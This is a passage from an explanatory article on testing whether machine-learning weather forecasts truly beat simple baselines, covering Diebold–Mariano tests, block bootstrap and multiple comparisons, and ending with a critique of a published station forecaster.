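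The evidence for single learned forecasts is more mixed. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, compared HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather using the same starting data and the same truth. Pangu-Weather's 12-hour forecasts were worse at identifying record heat than HRES's two-day forecasts under all four ways of combining results from different places, and unequal starting data can't explain the gap. After allowing for over- and under-forecasting, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* found that learned and physical models contain similar amounts of information about extremes. Biegert and colleagues found GraphCast and FuXi, another learned model, the most informative in most settings.

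A new global model no longer stands out by beating ECMWF's physical ensemble. Astra did so on 98% of combinations, but its CRPS was statistically indistinguishable from that of GenCast, an older learned ensemble, on 85% of them. Its main advantage over GenCast is that it took about a tenth of the computing power to train.

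## Whether the advantage is larger than chance

A forecaster that is no better than its baseline will have the lower error in about half of all test periods. In the nine-day temperature sample from the first section, the forecaster's absolute error on days 2 to 10 was smaller than persistence's by 7, 1, −1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 0 and 0 °C. The mean difference is 2.1 °C, and the standard deviation is 2.8 °C. Dividing the standard deviation by √9 gives a standard error of 0.93 °C, which is roughly how much the mean would vary from one nine-day sample to another.

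The mean is 2.26 standard errors above zero. With nine values, it would need to be at least 2.31 standard errors above zero to pass the usual 5% test, which wrongly finds a difference between two equally good forecasts one time in twenty. So a skill score of 0.46 narrowly fails the test, even if we treat the nine days as independent.

### One difference for each start time

The calculation uses the difference in error at each start time because both forecasts are for the same weather. A stormy week raises both errors, and subtracting them removes most of that shared variation. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (2023) reports that the differences between two models' scores varied far less than the scores did. For the same reason, *Observation-guided Interpolation Using Graph Neural Networks for High-Resolution Nowcasting in Switzerland* (2025) gives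 uncertainties only for differences in score.

Suppose a station network issues 730 next-day temperature forecasts over two years, with an MAE of 1.90 °C compared with 2.00 °C for damped persistence. If the absolute errors of the two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and their correlation is 0.68, the standard deviation of their difference is 1.5 × √(2 − 2 × 0.68) = 1.2 °C. Testing the two forecasts on different days would raise that standard deviation to 2.1 °C, and detecting the same advantage would take about three times as many forecasts.

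### Effective sample size

Subtraction doesn't make neighbouring days independent. If a high-pressure system stalls for a week, the network may beat the baseline every day for the same reason, so those seven days are worth only two or three independent ones. The usual correction replaces the number of forecasts n with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the differences at consecutive start times. With 730 forecasts and r = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 243, and the standard error grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

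| Two-year example | Days treated as independent | With r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 730 | 243 |
| Mean difference (°C) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error (°C) | 1.2/√730 = 0.044 | 1.2/√243 = 0.077 |
| Mean difference in standard errors | 2.25 | 1.30 |
| 95% interval (°C) | 0.01 to 0.19 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

The interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The network's advantage appears significant without the correction, but the corrected interval includes zero, so two years of forecasts are not enough to show that the network beats damped persistence. They also don't rule out an advantage, since one of 0.25 °C is compatible with the data.

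*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) applies this formula separately at every grid point and keeps the effective sample size between 2 and n. The formula assumes that the autocorrelation falls by the same factor at each step. If it falls more slowly, the standard error is still too small.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for comparing two forecasts in 1995. It estimates the autocorrelation at several lags instead of assuming a steady fade. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out the usual version, which includes a correction for small samples:

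1. For each start time t, subtract the forecaster's error measure from the baseline's to get d(t). The measure can be absolute error, squared error or CRPS.
2. Calculate the mean difference d̄ and the autocovariances γⱼ = (1/n) Σ [d(t) − d̄][d(t − j) − d̄]. The first of these, γ₀, is the variance.
3. Calculate the long-run variance ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁), where h is the lead time divided by the interval between start times.
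4. Calculate DM = d̄/√(ω²/n).
5. Multiply DM by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n] and compare the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For large n, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

A three-day forecast issued daily has h = 3, so the test uses two autocovariances. A next-day forecast has h = 1, so step 3 makes no correction for autocorrelation. In the two-year example, the textbook test would therefore use the standard error of 0.044 °C and wrongly give a significant result.

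The rule for h comes from the best possible forecast, whose errors are related only when the forecast periods overlap. The errors of simple baselines can be related even when the periods don't overlap. Climatology, for instance, is wrong in the same direction on every day of a long warm spell. Coroneo and Iacone (2021) simulated the consequences in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, using a version of the test that estimates ω² from the slowest cycles in the differences. The table shows their results for 100 forecasts. In the last column, the true mean difference equals the standard deviation of the random shocks.

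| Autocorrelation of the differences | False positives, 4 cycles | False positives, 21 cycles | Real difference detected, 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 14% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 29% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 52% | 37% |

Using only a few slow cycles keeps the false positive rate near the intended 5% up to moderate autocorrelation. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, neither setting is reliable with 100 forecasts. It therefore helps to plot the autocorrelation of the differences before running any test, and to add lags in step 3 up to the point where it has faded.

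In short records, the sum in step 3 can be negative, which leaves no standard error to calculate. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and h = 6, and over 40% of the time with eight. They recommend an estimate based on slow cycles, like the one in the table, because it can't be negative.

A different problem arises when the models are nested, meaning that one is a special case of the other. Damped persistence is an autoregression with one weight, so it is nested in an autoregression with two. If the second weight is zero, the two models' forecasts converge as the training data grow. Estima's software help page *DMARIANO* explains that the numerator and denominator of the test then both shrink towards zero, so the usual critical values no longer apply. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and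 Gutknecht, 2024) avoids this by adding a random perturbation to both. The problem matters less to someone choosing between two trained forecasters, because the estimation errors in their weights affect the forecasts people will use.

The advantage may also change over time, for example if a network does better in winter. The standard formula counts such a change as random variation. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy*, correct for this by measuring the variation around a local mean instead of the mean of the whole test period.

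### The block bootstrap

A block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by building artificial test periods from pieces of the real one. It draws blocks of consecutive start times at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original. The errors of both forecasts at each start time stay paired. The analyst calculates the mean difference for, say, 10,000 such series and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure works for a skill score, an RMSE or any other measure without a simple formula for its standard error.

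Block length matters because every join between blocks breaks the autocorrelation. For the two-year example, the standard error should be 0.077 °C. The next table shows what the bootstrap gives on average if the autocorrelation declines steadily from 0.5.

| Block length | Blocks in two years | Standard error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 730 | 0.044 |
| 7 days | 104 | 0.069 |
| 14 days | 52 | 0.073 |
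| 30 days | 24 | 0.075 |

One-day blocks give the same result as ignoring autocorrelation. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts* (2015) used them for 92 days of spring forecasts, on the assumption that each day was fully independent. Thirty-day blocks remove most of the bias, but with only 24 of them the standard error is uncertain by about 15%. Two-week blocks are a reasonable compromise here. Blocks should also be longer than the lead time, and a useful check is whether doubling their length changes the interval by more than a little.

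Software can choose the block length from the autocorrelation of the differences. *GenCast* (2023) did this separately for each variable, level and lead time when it compared Google's learned ensemble with ECMWF's over 2019. Its blocks varied randomly in length around the chosen average. The two ensembles started at different hours, so the paper paired each GenCast forecast with an ECMWF forecast started six hours earlier.

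### How much testing a small gain needs

Most upgrades to a weather model bring only small gains, which are hard to tell from chance. Geer (2016), in *Significance of forecast scores*, measured the role of chance at ECMWF. He ran the forecasting system twice over two and a half years, changing only the number of parallel processors. This changes tiny rounding errors, which grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, but it can't make the forecasts better or worse on average. Over 60 forecasts, the five-day errors of the two runs could still differ by 1%. With a t-test that didn't correct for autocorrelation, 3 of 31 such batches showed a significant difference, about twice as many as there should have been.

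The differences had a correlation of 0.15 between forecasts 12 hours apart and 0.07 between those 24 hours apart. The simple formula for effective sample size would widen the interval by 16%. Geer recommends 22%, because the correlation at 24 hours is higher than the formula assumes. He also warns that a few hundred forecasts are too few to estimate the correction reliably, so it is better to use a longer record.

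| Real change in five-day error | Forecasts needed | Time with two forecasts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 424 | 7 months |
| 0.5%, allowing for four independent tests | 674 | 11 months |
| 0.2% | about 3,000 | 4 years |

A single satellite instrument is worth about 0.5%. These figures apply to hemispheric averages from two very similar systems. For a station, the number of forecasts can be estimated from the standard deviation s of the differences and the smallest advantage D worth detecting:

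n = (2.8 s/D)² × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a significant result if the advantage is real. With s = 1.2 °C, r = 0.5 and D = 0.10 °C, the test requires about 3,390 daily forecasts, or more than nine years. Detecting an advantage of 0.20 °C requires a quarter as many, or a little over two years. Few station records are long enough for a convincing test of a gain of a few percent over damped persistence.

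Global models can pass a significance test with one year of data because averaging over the whole Earth removes much of the random variation. *GraphCast* (2022) applied Geer's method to 730 forecasts from 2018. The effective sample size ranged from 16 to 501, depending on the variable, level and lead time. For two-metre temperature 12 hours ahead, it was 39, and HRES had the lower error by 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be significant. Treating the 730 forecasts as independent would have given about nine standard errors. Two days ahead, GraphCast had the lower error by 23 standard errors, which would remain significant after any plausible correction.

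That certainty disappears over smaller areas and shorter periods. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) compares GraphCast with HRES on geopotential at 500 hPa. Over southern Brazil in July, GraphCast's five-day errors appeared 48% larger than those of HRES. A test on 61 start times gave a p-value of 0.16, meaning that equally good forecasts would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

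### Many variables and lead times

Testing four variables at three lead times makes twelve comparisons. If they were independent and the forecaster had no real advantage or disadvantage anywhere, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Šidák correction reduces this to 5% by using a stricter level for each test:

level for each test = 1 − 0.95^(1/N)

With N = 12, the significance level is 0.4%, and a difference has to exceed about 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.96. This is too strict when the tests overlap, as they do for neighbouring lead times. Geer estimated that the usual set of scores outside the tropics contains only about four independent tests, one for each hemisphere at medium and at longer lead times. The overlap also makes false positives tend to cluster at neighbouring lead times, so a small advantage on several consecutive days may come from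 a single chance fluctuation.

For a map or a large scorecard, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more practical. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by N, and declares that result and all those before it significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.200, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. With the Šidák correction, only the first two would be. *Long-Range Distillation* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for its maps.

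GenCast did at least as well as ECMWF's ensemble in 96% of the cases on its scorecard for ensemble-mean RMSE, and significantly better in 82%. Chance alone would make it significantly better in about 2.5% of cases, so the overall advantage is not in doubt, though a few of the individual significant results could be false positives.

Comparing many forecasters creates the same problem. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) uses a model confidence set, which drops forecasters step by step until a statistical test can no longer distinguish the remaining ones from the best. Reporting that group is more honest than naming a winner that leads by a tiny margin.

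### Training runs and unusual years

Neural networks usually start training from random weights and see the data in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different forecasters. Suppose five runs of the station network have MAEs of 1.84, 1.87, 1.90, 1.92 and 1.97 °C. Their mean is 1.90 °C and their standard deviation is 0.05 °C, which is half the network's apparent advantage over damped persistence.

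Someone who will use one particular trained network can test that network alone and ignore this variation. A paper claiming that its type of network beats damped persistence should include the variation between runs in the standard error, which rises from 0.077 to √(0.077² + 0.05²) = 0.092 °C with one run, or to 0.080 °C when averaging the scores of five. Reporting only the run with an MAE of 1.84 °C would exaggerate the advantage by more than half.

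Repeated training takes much more computing for a global model than for a station network. GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 specialised processors. Its developers trained four versions on data ending in different years and found that more recent data generally helped. Because they trained each version only once, small differences between versions could partly reflect random variation in training.

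A test on a single year can also mislead because El Niño or unusually dry soil can favour one forecaster for months. Correcting for daily autocorrelation cannot remove this problem, and a bootstrap can only resample the weather that occurred. The tests in *GenCast* estimate the difference between forecasters over infinitely many years, assuming the climate stays the same, but use data only from 2019.

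Scoring each year separately is a simple check. If a forecaster is no better than its baseline and the years are independent, it has a 1 in 32 chance of beating the baseline in all five years of a rolling-origin test. Its chance of beating the baseline in at least four is almost 1 in 5, so four years out of five is much weaker evidence of an advantage.

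## A published station forecaster judged step by step

Papers rarely publish the full series of errors that a significance test needs, so readers usually have to judge a forecaster from a table of scores and a description of the data. The Itoshima network from the first section is a good case to practise on because Cheng and colleagues describe its data and settings clearly and report R-squared separately for all seven variables.

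The network is a multilayer perceptron, which passes its inputs through fully connected layers. This design is common but not state of the art. *Weather Forecasting Using Multilayer Perceptron Technique* (Nadaf, Harlapur and colleagues, 2025) reports an R-squared of 0.9985 and an MSE of 91.92 for a network of the same type. Together, these figures imply outcomes with a standard deviation of about 250, far too large for temperature or humidity. Pooling air pressure, which is near 1,000 hPa, with variables near zero could produce both that spread and a very high R-squared. Short lead times are also still common. *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) predicts four variables from the Jena station 40 minutes ahead, using six months of data.

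Cheng and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2024, and its public record lists no revision. The Kyushu University staff page for Ton Viet Ta, one of the four authors, lists a reviewed book chapter with the same title, published that year in *Proceedings of Workshop on Interdisciplinary Sciences 2023*, which Ta and his co-author Linh Thi Hoai Nguyen edited. The page, updated in August 2026, lists no later paper on Itoshima's weather and no reply to critics. The figures in this section come from the preprint.

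### The scores and the rivals

The network predicts the next ten-minute reading from the last three. It has 344 nodes in its hidden layer and 9,983 adjustable weights. The study compares it with two other neural networks, a simple recurrent network (RNN) and an LSTM, but not with a persistence, climatology or ARIMA forecast.

The last two columns of the table show the correlation between successive readings in the test data that a simple baseline would need to match the network. This correlation is (1 + R²)/2 for persistence and √R² for damped persistence, where R² is the network's score.

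| Variable | R², network | R², simple RNN | R², LSTM | ρ where persistence ties | ρ where damped persistence ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.25 | 0.9965 | 0.9965 |
| Humidity | 0.968 | 0.929 | 0.641 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Temperature | 0.966 | 0.958 | 0.409 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Solar radiation | 0.870 | 0.840 | 0.523 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| Wind speed | 0.831 | 0.768 | 0.175 | 0.916 | 0.912 |
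| Wind direction | 0.551 | 0.413 | 0.228 | 0.776 | 0.742 |
| Rain | 0.018 | −0.271 | 0.040 | 0.509 | 0.134 |

The LSTM's R-squared of 0.040 for rain is probably a misprint for −0.040. The text describes that value as negative, and R-squared can't exceed the squared correlation, which is 0.009 here.

Beating this LSTM is weak evidence that the network forecasts well. Pressure hardly changes in ten minutes, so a well-trained LSTM should easily stay close to the last reading, but this one's squared error for pressure is about 107 times the network's. It also did badly on its own training data. Poor training is therefore a more likely cause than the LSTM's complexity, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may have hurt it.

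The simple RNN is a stronger competitor and nearly matches the network. Averaged over all seven variables, the network's MSE is 0.00742 and the RNN's is 0.00761, a difference of 2.5%. The study gives one score for each model and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, which can be much more than 2.5%. For example, TensorFlow's tutorial on the Jena data trains the same small network twice, written in two equivalent ways, and gets MSEs of 0.0080 and 0.0059, a difference of 26%.

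The average also depends heavily on wind direction. Cheng and colleagues rescaled each variable by its range in the training data, so an error of 36° counts as 0.1. If the wind blew equally often from every direction, then with an R-squared of 0.551, direction would account for about 70% of the network's average squared error.

### How much does the weather change in ten minutes?

Persistence's error is a one-line calculation from the Itoshima data, but the paper doesn't link to the data. It does print the fourteen night-time readings from the first section, which cover the first two hours of the test period.

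Comparing them with the network requires converting its R-squared into an error in ordinary units. This conversion uses the standard deviation of the test readings, which the paper doesn't report, so the table assumes plausible values for autumn on the coast of Kyushu.

| Variable | Assumed standard deviation | Network's RMSE over the whole test | Persistence's RMSE over the first two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
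| Pressure | 5 hPa | 0.42 hPa | 0.09 hPa |
| Temperature | 4 °C | 0.74 °C | 0.21 °C |
| Humidity | 15 points | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |

That night was calm, so the last two columns aren't a fair comparison, but they do show how much worse persistence would have to be for the forecaster to beat it. For pressure, persistence's mean squared error over the 47 test days would have to be about 23 times what it was that night. That would be an RMSE of 0.42 hPa, which corresponds to pressure rising or falling by 2.5 hPa an hour. This happens in storms but not on a typical autumn day. The factor is 12 for temperature and only 6 for humidity, where a few sunny mornings and sea breezes could account for part of the increase.

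As a second check on temperature, TensorFlow's tutorial uses hourly readings from the public Jena record. Persistence one hour ahead has an MSE of 0.0121 in units of the training data's variance, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.988 and an autocorrelation of 0.994. Persistence at Jena scores higher at one hour than the Itoshima network does at ten minutes.

Part of that score comes from the difference between summer and winter, which a 47-day test mostly lacks. If temperature at Itoshima had only a quarter of the variance it had at Jena but changed as much from hour to hour, persistence's R-squared at one hour would be 0.95. If its squared error also grows in proportion to the lead time, its R-squared at ten minutes would be 0.992 and the autocorrelation 0.996, compared with a break-even value of 0.983. Jena is inland and has a different climate, and sensor noise could lower the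 ten-minute figure, but the estimate could be off by a lot and still exceed the break-even value.

About half of the squared error in the network's temperature forecasts arises because they are too high or low on average, or vary by the wrong amount, faults that persistence largely avoids. This follows from Murphy's formula, because the forecasts' correlation with the outcomes is 0.992, which gives a squared correlation of 0.984, compared with an R-squared of 0.966. A straight-line correction fitted to earlier forecasts might remove much of this part of the error, but even a perfect correction would only raise the break-even autocorrelation for damped persistence to 0.992, still below the estimate from Jena.

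### Radiation, wind and rain

Solar radiation and wind speed are harder to judge. A passing cloud can cut sunlight by more than half within ten minutes, and gusts make successive wind readings differ even in steady weather, so both variables have lower autocorrelation. A network that averages three readings can smooth out some of the gusts and could well beat persistence on wind speed. Exponential smoothing is the fair baseline for that variable.

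Cheng and colleagues point out that the network sometimes predicts negative radiation and rain. Setting these values to zero can't increase the error and would probably reduce it a little.

The score for wind direction partly reflects how the station records it. The network treats direction as an ordinary number from 0 to 360, and the printed readings include calm moments recorded as 0°, the same value as a north wind. At half past one, the direction goes from 327° to 11°, a turn of 44° that changes the number by 316. Five such jumps, each across north or into or out of a 0° reading, account for more than 99% of persistence's squared error in the sample. An R-squared of 0.551 on this scale is almost impossible to interpret. TensorFlow's tutorial avoids the problem by converting speed and direction into two wind components before training.

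For rain, an R-squared of 0.018 means the network barely beats a constant forecast. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it fails here and blame the many dry readings. The forecasts do contain some information, because their correlation with the observed rain is 0.486. If they were scaled correctly, R-squared could reach 0.24. Damped persistence needs an autocorrelation of only 0.134 to match the published score. Rain that is falling now will often still be falling in ten minutes, so the autocorrelation is probably higher than that, though a gauge that records light rain in occasional steps could lower it.

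### The split

The training data run from 1 April to 31 October 2022, and the test data run from 15 October to 30 November 2021, plus one reading at 00:00 on 1 December. The paper gives the end of the test period as 1 December 2022, but the number of readings fits 2021. The counts match a complete record of 144 readings a day.

Testing on a period before the training data goes against the advice in *Deep Learning with Python* and can't show whether the network would keep working as sensors age. Here the order probably did little to inflate the scores, because the two periods are four months apart and share no readings or weather systems.

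The choice of months matters more. Cheng and colleagues trained on 2022 data to capture the weather's periodic structure, but the seven months they used don't cover a full yearly cycle. The training data include no November days, while 30 of the 47 test days fall in November. This makes the test harder for the network and may explain some of the error in its temperature forecasts. The test also omits midwinter, summer heat and the early-summer rainy season, so even a convincing win would apply only to autumn.

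Cheng and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of hidden nodes by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. Their grid appears to contain 2,125 combinations, which would require more than 10,000 training runs. They don't say whether the folds were random. If they were, overlapping windows could have leaked data between folds and favoured a network that memorises. This can't have inflated the final scores, because the 2021 data weren't used in the cross-validation.

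Choosing the number of layers may have caused a smaller leak. The paper justifies a single hidden layer by saying that more layers didn't significantly improve "the test accuracy". If that means accuracy on the 2021 data, the design was chosen partly from results on the test period.

Cheng and colleagues did several things correctly. They rescaled the test data using only the minimum and maximum of the training data, tuned the main settings without the test period, and gave the rival networks the same data. They also published the weaker scores for wind and rain alongside the stronger ones, so readers can see how uneven the results are.

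### The argument against linear models

Cheng and colleagues justify leaving out linear methods with a chart of the correlations between the seven variables. It shows no clear linear relationship between any pair, so they conclude that linear regression may not suit the data. But the chart compares different variables at the same moment. For a forecast, the relevant relationship is between each variable and its own value ten minutes earlier, which is close to a straight line for pressure and temperature.

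A linear regression on the same 21 inputs would have 154 weights, including the constants, and take less than a second to fit. At Jena, TensorFlow's linear model used only the current hour's readings and had a skill of 0.28 over persistence for temperature one hour ahead. The small network with three hours of readings, a design much like Itoshima's, had a skill of 0.34 in one training run and 0.51 in the other. The validation data also decided when training stopped, which raises all three scores a little. So a small network can beat both persistence and a simple linear model at a single station.

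Including these baselines was already normal practice. In 2020, Rasp and colleagues wrote in *WeatherBench* that a useful forecast system has to beat persistence and a weekly climatology. *Weather2K* (2023), a benchmark of Chinese ground stations, reports results for persistence and three kinds of regression. For humidity 168 steps ahead, persistence has an MSE of 1.40 and linear regression has 0.58.

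### The results table the study needed

The table below has the columns that would have answered the question. The network's RMSE is calculated from its R-squared and given in units of s, the standard deviation of each variable in the test data.

| Variable and measure | Network | Persistence | Damped persistence | Climatology | Linear regression, same inputs | Skill over best baseline, with 95% interval |
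|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, RMSE | 0.08 s | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Humidity, RMSE | 0.18 s | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Temperature, RMSE | 0.18 s | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Radiation, daylight RMSE | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Wind speed, RMSE | 0.41 s | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
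| Wind direction, vector RMSE | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Rain or no rain, equitable threat score | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Rain amount, RMSE | 0.99 s | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |

The values should be in physical units such as degrees and hectopascals, which would also make s unnecessary. Most of the gaps would take an afternoon to fill. The exception is climatology, which needs more than seven months of readings. A nearby official station with a long record could supply it.

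The intervals would be wide because the test's 6,766 forecasts cover only 47 days. If the daily differences in error had a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, those 47 days would provide about as much information as 16 independent days.

The same table is needed for longer lead times, because the paper's introduction stresses farming and tourism, where few decisions depend on the next ten minutes. *Regional Weather Variable Predictions by Machine Learning* (2024) gives separate errors for each variable at twelve lead times, from 15 minutes to three hours.

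### Verdict

The study does not show that the network has skill. Repeating the last reading almost certainly predicts pressure better than the network does, and the same is very likely true for temperature and probably true for humidity. These are the three variables with the most impressive scores. The network may beat persistence on radiation and wind speed, but we would need the data to find out. The wind direction score needs recalculating before anyone can judge it, and the network is of little use for rain as it stands.

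These judgements rest on assumed standard deviations, two hours of readings and a station in Germany. Cheng and colleagues could replace all three by publishing seven numbers, the ten-minute autocorrelations of the 2021 readings.
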